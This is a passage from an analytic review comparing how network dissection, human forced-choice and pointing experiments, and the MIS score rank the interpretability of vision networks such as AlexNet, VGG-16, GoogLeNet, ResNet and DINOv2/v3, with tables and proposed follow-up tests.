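The role of locality is surprising because Zimmermann and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2023 and found that the local contrast of a unit's activation maps did not predict how well people understood the unit.

The two results can both be true because the 2023 analysis compared units within the same network, while the 2026 correlation compares the averages of six networks. A relationship between averages need not hold for individual features. For example, a training method might make features both more focal and easier to understand, even if the most focal features within each model are no easier to understand than the rest. Correlating locality with localizability across the roughly 1,000 features of a single model would be a more direct test.

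The measurements also differ. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged contrast over ImageNet's validation images, most of which activate a given unit only weakly, whereas the Hoyer measure is computed from the nine images that activate a feature most. Knowing where a feature is active also matters more for pointing than for choosing between two whole images.

Colin and colleagues see DINOv3 as a sign that developers can improve interpretability by training for locality. DINOv3 scores nine points higher than DINOv2 in the pointing task, with about the same accuracy on ImageNet, and they attribute the gain to a training objective that promotes local features. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) describes this objective, called Gram anchoring, as a way to get smoother features, but it also lists a larger model and more data among the changes from DINOv2. The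 comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the objective. The two models also score almost the same in the naming task.

### Training a model on human similarity judgments

The 2026 conference paper on perceptual alignment reports the same pointing scores and test statistics for the same six models as the larger study, so it isn't a replication. It adds alignment figures for each model, which help explain why fine similarity judgments did not predict interpretability. On NIGHTS, all six models agree with people between 83.5 and 87.8 percent of the time, a range so narrow that even a real effect would be hard to see. Agreement on coarse judgments is lower and more varied, from 40.8 to 50.7 percent, where guessing gives 33 percent.

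A workshop paper tested the effect of fine similarity by changing it. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, compared DINOv2 and DINOv3 with a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had trained further on the NIGHTS judgments. They used the same pointing task and analysed the responses of 119 people:

| Model | Agreement with NIGHTS judgments | ImageNet accuracy | Localizability |
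|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 84.0% | 71.2 |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 83.9% | 78.1 |
| DINOv2 trained on NIGHTS | 95.5% | 77.0% | 86.8 |

The additional training raised localizability by almost 16 points, to about the level of the supervised ViT-B. This gain is stronger evidence of a cause than the correlations, because both versions of DINOv2 share their architecture and original training. The result also complicates the finding that fine similarity doesn't matter, which may hold only within the narrow range covered by the six models.

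But similarity may not be the direct cause. The retrained model's features looked more focal and less visually rich to the researchers, so the training may have helped by making features easier to point to. Training on random judgments about the same images would show whether the human answers are necessary. In this case, making the model more interpretable also lowered its ImageNet accuracy by seven points.

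In this study, DINOv3 was not significantly more interpretable than DINOv2, despite a seven-point difference in their medians. This weakens the case for DINOv3 as an example of successful training for locality.

### Evidence from other researchers

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the pointing and naming experiments, or a direct reply to them. In their position paper *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) describe the work on comparing models as thin. They argue that whether people can understand a model has to be measured with independent evaluators, not inferred.

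The closest outside check, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, uses automated scores. It covers three of the same kinds of model: a vision transformer, DINOv2 and SigLIP. It trains three types of sparse autoencoder on each of three image datasets, which gives nine comparisons, and scores the features in two ways.

The MonoSemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other. It ranks the vision transformer first, DINOv2 second and SigLIP last in all nine comparisons, the same order as in the naming task. For the other score, a language model is given captions of image patches and the feature's activations, and guesses what the feature detects. It then uses this guess to predict the activations on other patches, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. On this score, the vision transformer comes last in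 six of the nine comparisons, including all three with TopK autoencoders, the type that Colin and colleagues used.

The second score is closer to a test of understanding, because it requires predictions about new images. But it depends on captions, which may leave out the visual detail that defines a feature, and the TopK scores on ImageNet were all below 0.1. The evidence that it agrees with people is also limited. In a survey of 16 people about two features, its results and people's had a correlation of 0.62 across 14 images, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

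## The rankings compared, and why they differ

Network dissection ranks ResNet above GoogLeNet, the MIS ranks them the other way round, and the human experiments found little difference between them. The rankings conflict partly because the studies used different versions of ResNet. The dissection results are for a 152-layer ResNet trained on either objects or scenes, while the human results and the published MIS figures are for ResNet-50.

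### The models the measures have in common

The table gives a network's place or score on each measure, with a dash where nobody has published a result:

| Measure | AlexNet | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ResNet | Training data | Layers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique detectors, general order | 4th | 2nd | 3rd | 1st (ResNet-152) | ImageNet and Places | last convolutional | units |
| Unique detectors, ImageNet only | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 1st (ResNet-152) | ImageNet | last convolutional | units |
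| Forced choice, 2023 | – | – | highest of nine models | 83% (ResNet-50) | ImageNet | sample from most of the network | units |
| MIS | – | 0.893 | 0.908 | 0.874 (ResNet-50) | ImageNet | nearly all | units |
| Forced choice with matched categories | – | 77.1% | – | 76.2% (ResNet-50) | ImageNet | 11 in VGG-16, 43 in ResNet-50 | units |
| Forced choice with matched categories | – | 81.5% | – | 85.1% (ResNet-50) | ImageNet | 11 in VGG-16, 43 in ResNet-50 | learned directions |

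The MIS figures for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are the ones that Colin and colleagues quote from the 2024 survey, as 89.27 and 87.40 percent.

The ImageNet row is the fairest one to compare with the human scores and the MIS, because those also come from networks trained on ImageNet. Both that row and the MIS rank GoogLeNet above VGG-16 and ResNet above DenseNet, although the versions of ResNet and DenseNet tested were different. The two rankings differ on whether ResNet and DenseNet belong above or below the two older designs.

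The version of a network can matter as much as its architecture. The MIS survey includes more than a dozen ResNet-50s with different training recipes. One with group normalization scores 0.901, higher than VGG-16, while the ResNet-50 in the table scores lower than VGG-16. So the MIS doesn't consistently rank either architecture above the other.

A closer comparison should be possible, since Zimmermann and colleagues included ResNet-152, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16 in their survey, though not AlexNet. Their paper plots the averages of most models without giving the numbers.

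The two methods' broad conclusions also concern mostly different models. Dissection showed an improvement from AlexNet (2012) to the deeper networks of the next few years. The human experiments start with GoogLeNet (2014) and show no improvement up to ConvNeXt (2022). Both results could be true, because no forced-choice experiment has included AlexNet.

### How a count and an average can disagree

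Dissection counts the different concepts in a layer, while the human experiments and the MIS average over units. These can rank the same two layers in opposite ways. Suppose 40 percent of the units in a narrow layer match a concept, and 20 percent of the units in a wide one:

| | Narrow layer | Wide layer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 256 | 2,048 |
| Units that match a concept | 102 | 410 |
| Share of units that match | 40% | 20% |
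| Units per matched concept | 1.6 | 5 |
| Different concepts | 64 | 82 |
| Different concepts per unit | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The wide layer has four times as many detectors, but a randomly chosen unit in it is only half as likely to be one. Duplicates shrink the wide layer's lead because only distinct concepts count. With five detectors per concept, it is still ahead by 82 concepts to 64. The two layers would tie if it had 6.4 detectors per concept, and with eight it would fall behind, with only 51 concepts.

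In the same example, a forced-choice average can change little even though the share of matching units halves. If people choose correctly in 95 percent of trials for matching units and 70 percent for the others, the narrow layer scores 80 percent and the wide one 75. That five-point difference is about the smallest the 2023 experiment could detect.

Zhou and colleagues considered dividing by the number of units but preferred the count because it reflects the diversity of concepts a layer covers. The count is reasonable for someone who wants to know how many different things they could read off a layer, but someone hoping to understand a randomly chosen unit needs the average.

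Real networks show that averaging does not always reverse dissection's order. The workshop counts from 2017 cover objects only, but they allow both calculations for AlexNet and ResNet-152:

| Network | Training data | Share of units that detect an object | Different objects per 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 19% | 8.2 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 42% | 3.7 |
| AlexNet | Places | 32% | 15.6 |
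| ResNet-152 | Places | 38% | 4.1 |

A forced-choice average counts duplicate detectors in full, so its nearest equivalent here is the share of units that detect an object. ResNet-152 leads on that share with both kinds of training data. AlexNet leads only when duplicates are removed and the remaining count is divided by the number of units, and neither the human experiments nor the MIS does this. Averaging alone therefore can't fully explain why the rankings differ. However, the most important comparison is between ResNet and GoogLeNet, and the same counts are not available for GoogLeNet.

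Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between the number of ResNet-152 units that detect an object and the average IoU of those units, so duplicates are not a sign of poor detectors.

A more promising explanation is that the two measures depend on different units. In the MIS survey, the best units are about equally clear in every model, and most of the variation between models comes from the worst ones. Among the nine models that people tested, GoogLeNet comes first both on average and at the 5th percentile, so even its least clear units score comparatively well. Dissection doesn't count the least clear units, so a network with many clear units and many unintelligible ones could do well in dissection and badly on the MIS.

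### How far layer width explains the 2017 order

The count of unique detectors may favour wide layers, and in the standard designs the final layers differ in width by a factor of almost nine:

| Network | Layers in the network | Channels at the end of the convolutional part | Place in dissection's general order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 161 | 2,208 | 2nd |
| ResNet-152 | 152 | 2,048 | 1st |
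| GoogLeNet | 22 | 1,024 | 4th |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 512 | 3rd |
| AlexNet | 8 | 256 | 5th |

These five networks form ten pairs, and the wider network has more unique detectors in eight of them. The exceptions are ResNet-152, which has more than the wider DenseNet-161, and VGG-16, which has more than the wider GoogLeNet. Among the four original networks, the ImageNet order matches the order by width.

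Among the networks trained on scenes, VGG ranks above GoogLeNet, which is hard to explain by width. VGG has half as many units, so it must match more than twice as many concepts per unit to rank higher. The GoogLeNet units that Bau and colleagues show as examples come from an earlier block with 832 channels, but that is still much wider than VGG's last layer. GoogLeNet is ahead when the networks are trained on ImageNet, so width can't explain why VGG gains more from scene training.

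Depth explains the ranking no better than width does, because sorting the five networks by either gives the same order. Both therefore give the same ten pairwise predictions, two of which are wrong. Bau and colleagues attributed the ranking to depth, but comparing these networks can't establish whether depth or width is responsible.

The experiments on AlexNet provide more direct evidence, because widening its last layer beyond 768 units added few unique detectors. If the number of unique detectors levels off at a similar width in other architectures, ResNet's lead over GoogLeNet can't come from having 2,048 units instead of 1,024. But the number may level off at a greater width in deeper networks, since they might have more concepts to separate.

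The number of concepts also grows much more slowly than the number of units. ResNet-152 has eight times as many units as AlexNet, but detects only 3.6 times as many different objects after training on ImageNet and 2.1 times as many after training on Places. Training AlexNet on Places instead of ImageNet nearly doubles the number of different objects it detects, though the number of units stays the same.

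A fairer test would compare equal numbers of units. Suppose someone drew 256 of ResNet-152's 2,048 units at random. In the ImageNet version, 858 detectors share 75 objects, an average of 11.4 each. Each unit has a chance of 0.875 of being left out, so if the detectors were spread evenly, the chance of missing an object entirely would be

0.875^11.4 ≈ 0.22

The sample would then match about 59 of the 75 objects, compared with 21 for AlexNet. For the networks trained on Places, the same calculation gives 59 objects for ResNet-152 and 40 for AlexNet.

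These are upper limits for ResNet-152, because its detectors are not spread evenly across objects. Objects with only one or two units would often drop out of the sample, while common ones such as dogs would keep many. ResNet-152 could still lead at equal width, but the totals alone can't show whether it would, so the draw would have to be repeated with each unit's actual label.

### Where the measures agree on other factors

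Comparisons of layers and training methods give a more mixed picture than the ranking of architectures:

| Factor | Network dissection | Human tests and MIS | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers | more object and scene detectors | MIS mostly rises; human scores for units mostly do not | partly |
| Wider layers | more unique detectors, up to a point | higher average MIS | yes |
| Batch normalization | fewer detectors | lower MIS in normalization layers | yes |
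| Training on labels instead of self-supervision | more unique detectors | higher scores for pointing and naming | yes |
| Architecture | ResNet-152 first | GoogLeNet first | no |
| Longer training | count rises, then levels off | MIS peaks early, then falls | no |
| Higher accuracy | more unique object detectors | lower MIS | no |

Dissection and the human experiments agree less about layer depth than they seem to. Dissection found that later layers match more complex concepts, which doesn't mean their units are easier to understand. In the forced-choice experiments of Colin and colleagues, the correlation between depth and the score for single units was 0.09 in ResNet-50 and 0.24 in VGG-16, neither significant after correction for multiple tests. With learned directions, the correlations rose to 0.35 and 0.38, both significant. Later layers may therefore contain clearer patterns that single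 units don't isolate.

The results on width also measure different things. A wider layer has more units that could match a new concept, so its count of distinct concepts can rise even if its average unit gets no clearer. The MIS result concerns the average unit, but it compares existing layers that differ in depth and function as well as width.

Dissection tested batch normalization by comparing the convolutional units of AlexNets with and without it, whereas the MIS survey compared types of layer. So the survey's result doesn't show that adding batch normalization makes a network's other units less clear. The survey also includes VGG-11, VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19, each with and without batch normalization, and comparing these four pairs would be a better test, much closer to the AlexNet experiment.

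The advantage of training on labels appears in both the AlexNets of 2017 and the vision transformers that Colin and colleagues compared in 2026. But the 2026 study tested features that matter for ImageNet classes, and Broden consists mostly of named objects, scenes and parts. Both choices could favour networks that learned from similar categories.

### Training time and accuracy

The measures seem to conflict most clearly on how interpretability changes during training. After the first pass through the training images, the number of concepts found in AlexNet more than doubles, while the MIS of a ResNet-50 declines.

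Much of this conflict disappears if dissection's results are expressed as a share of units. The share of AlexNet's units that matched any concept was 34 percent at the early stage, 40 percent around step 1.2 million and 39 percent around step 2.4 million. The detectors became more varied but not much more common. The share still did not decline overall, but the two results also come from different architectures, training images and layers.

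Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the MIS falls because complex features replace simple ones. Dissection offers little support for this, as Zhou and colleagues found no sign that units in AlexNet's last layer detect textures or materials before they detect objects or parts. One unit already matched snowy mountains at step 2,446, about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the training data. However, dissection can easily miss simple features, especially colours, which rarely reach an IoU of 0.04. So a layer with many clear colour units early in training would have a high MIS but few detectors.

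The two correlations between interpretability and accuracy come from different accuracy tests and different groups of networks. In network dissection, networks with more detectors tended to be more accurate on a new task, but this correlation depends heavily on the gap between supervised and self-supervised networks. The MIS survey covers models with at least some ImageNet training, and those with higher accuracy on ImageNet itself tended to have lower interpretability scores. This negative correlation could hold among supervised networks even if, as a group, they have more detectors than self-supervised ones.

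The three models with published MIS figures follow the survey's trend. GoogLeNet has the lowest accuracy (69 percent) and the highest MIS, VGG-16 is in the middle on both (72 percent accuracy), and ResNet-50 has the highest accuracy (76 percent) and the lowest MIS. In Dissection's batch normalization experiment, accuracy also rose slightly while the number of detectors fell.

### Last layer or whole network

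Dissection's ranking uses only the last convolutional layer, while the 2023 experiment sampled evenly across layers. The MIS averages over all units, so a layer with 2,048 units has 32 times as much influence as one with 64. A network whose last convolutional layer is easy to interpret but whose middle layers are mostly confusing would rank higher in dissection than in either of the other two rankings.

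SemanticLens provides some evidence that the choice of layer could explain part of the conflict, even without a difference in vocabulary. Like dissection, it covers only a late layer, and its results on accuracy are closer to dissection's than to those of the MIS, although it needs no concept list. But SemanticLens and the MIS also use different formulas, so the most direct test would be to compute the MIS for the last convolutional layer alone.

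GoogLeNet would probably have ranked first in the 2023 experiment even if a wider range of its layers had been sampled, because it also ranks first in the MIS survey, which covers nearly all layers of every model. The absence of normalization layers, which tend to have a lower MIS, may still have helped it in the experiment.

### Masks and whole-image averages

The measures also use activations differently. Dissection uses the activations at individual positions in the activation map, while the forced-choice experiments and the MIS rank images by the average activation over the whole map when the network is convolutional.

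Averaging a unit's activations over all positions can hide a small but strong response. The last activation maps of a ResNet have 7 by 7 positions for a standard image. If one image produces an activation of 10 at one position and 0 at the other 48, its average is about 0.2, while an image that produces a weak activation of 1 everywhere has an average of 1. Dissection would include the strong position in the unit's mask before any of the weak ones, but a forced-choice task would count the second image as more activating. People might therefore see reference images of diffuse backgrounds for a unit that dissection correctly labels as a detector of small objects.

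Nobody has measured how often this happens in each architecture. ResNet ranks first in dissection even though the shape of its maps gives it no obvious advantage. One position in its 7 by 7 map covers about 2 percent of the image, compared with 0.5 percent in VGG's 14 by 14 map, so ResNet's masks follow the outlines of small objects less closely.

### Clear patterns outside the concept list

Broden's limited vocabulary could also contribute to the difference. For example, one GoogLeNet unit responds to both jets and white ellipsoids. Broden has no label for white ellipsoids, but a person could probably recognize the shape from a few photographs.

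The journal version of the 2017 rater study shows which kinds of units suffer most. It divides the interpretable units in the last layer of a scene-trained AlexNet by the type of concept in their human description:

| Type of concept | Units | Human description accepted | Dissection's label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
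| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |

The gap is largest for textures. Raters nearly always accepted the human description of a texture unit but rejected most of dissection's labels for these units. A network with many clear texture units could therefore do better in a human experiment than in dissection. For scenes, dissection did slightly better than people.

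This gap could explain the conflicting rankings only if it were larger in GoogLeNet than in ResNet. The rater study covers only AlexNet, so there is no evidence either way. Vocabulary clearly affects individual units, but its effect on the order of these two networks is unknown.

Colin and colleagues object more broadly that dissection treats alignment with concepts as the same thing as interpretability. As evidence that the two can differ, they cite their finding that models that agreed with people's fine judgments of perceptual similarity were not easier to interpret. That finding is about how whole models judge similarity, so it doesn't test whether a unit that matches a labelled concept is easier to understand than one that doesn't.

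### Learned directions and the order of ResNet and VGG

Dissection and the 2023 experiment both scored single units, so the choice of basis can't directly explain why they disagree. It does affect how much weight the human ranking deserves, because the order of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 depends on it. VGG-16 is slightly ahead with single units, as it is on the MIS, but ResNet-50 leads by 3.6 points with learned directions, which is the same order as in dissection.

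Colin and colleagues' result for single units is consistent with the MIS, which scores single units. They describe their result for learned directions as contradicting the MIS, but this compares two different bases. It is unclear why dissection, which also used single units, ranked the models in the order that people gave only for learned directions.

One possible explanation is that ResNet has many clear features but spreads most of them over several units. With 2,048 units in the last layer, a few may still match each feature closely enough to pass dissection's low cut-off. The unique detector count would reflect only those few, while an average over units would include all the mixed ones. Learned directions remove much of the mixing, so ResNet's advantage would reappear.

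This account fits the results, but with only two networks the agreement may be a coincidence. The ResNets also differ in depth, and the dissection ranking of the two architectures is based on a single layer. Since dissection can score any direction, not just single units, researchers could test this account by applying dissection to the learned directions of both networks.

### Differences too small to rank

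Several gaps between models are no larger than the gap between two measurements of the same model. Colin and colleagues repeated the original task on nearly the same ResNet-50 units and got 78.8 percent, compared with 83.0 percent in 2023. They consider this a successful replication, which is fair for the overall level, but the 4.2-point drop is larger than the difference between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 in either basis. The new experiment recruited participants through a different website and took its images from a smaller set, so it shows how much such details can shift a score.

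The evidence for ResNet-50's lead with learned directions is also weaker than it looks from the reported p-value of 0.016. That value is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test, which allows for either model being ahead, would give about 0.03. The test compares participants, who all saw directions from the same 80 starting units per model, so it doesn't account for the chance that another sample of units would have given a different result. If scores vary between directions as much as they did between units in the 2023 pilot, the margin of error from sampling 80 per model is about 4.6 points, which is larger than the lead.

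Differences in the task baseline add to the problem. The baselines for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, for example, differ by 6.4 points, and nobody has published one for GoogLeNet or VGG-16. The MIS avoids sampling error by covering all units, but it could have the same bias, because it also gives credit for ruling out the wrong image.

The strongest explanation for why the human scores don't reproduce dissection's order is that they differ too little between networks. The experiments found no reliable order among the convolutional networks that both methods tested, so they don't contradict dissection. The MIS does rank these networks in a definite order, so its conflict with dissection needs another explanation. The most plausible explanations are the choice of layers and the treatment of unintelligible units, since both would lower ResNet's MIS without affecting its number of unique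 detectors.

### Applying both measures to the same units

None of these studies applies both network dissection and a forced-choice test to the same units. The closest is the 2017 rater study, in which people judged the labels that network dissection produced but did not predict how a unit would respond.

Researchers could check whether units with a higher IoU also have higher human scores without recruiting anyone new. The dataset from the 2023 experiment identifies the units that people tested, including 84 each from GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201, so researchers would only need to run dissection on them. With 84 units, a correlation of about 0.21 within one network would be statistically significant.

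A strong correlation within each network would mean that the two methods largely agree about individual units. The conflict between the rankings would then come mainly from the choice of layers and the way each method combines its scores. A weak correlation would suggest that the conflict comes from the concept list or the use of masks, and the units on which the methods disagree most would help to show which. Reproducing the 2017 ranking would also require human scores for the last layers of AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, because the sample has too few units from each layer.
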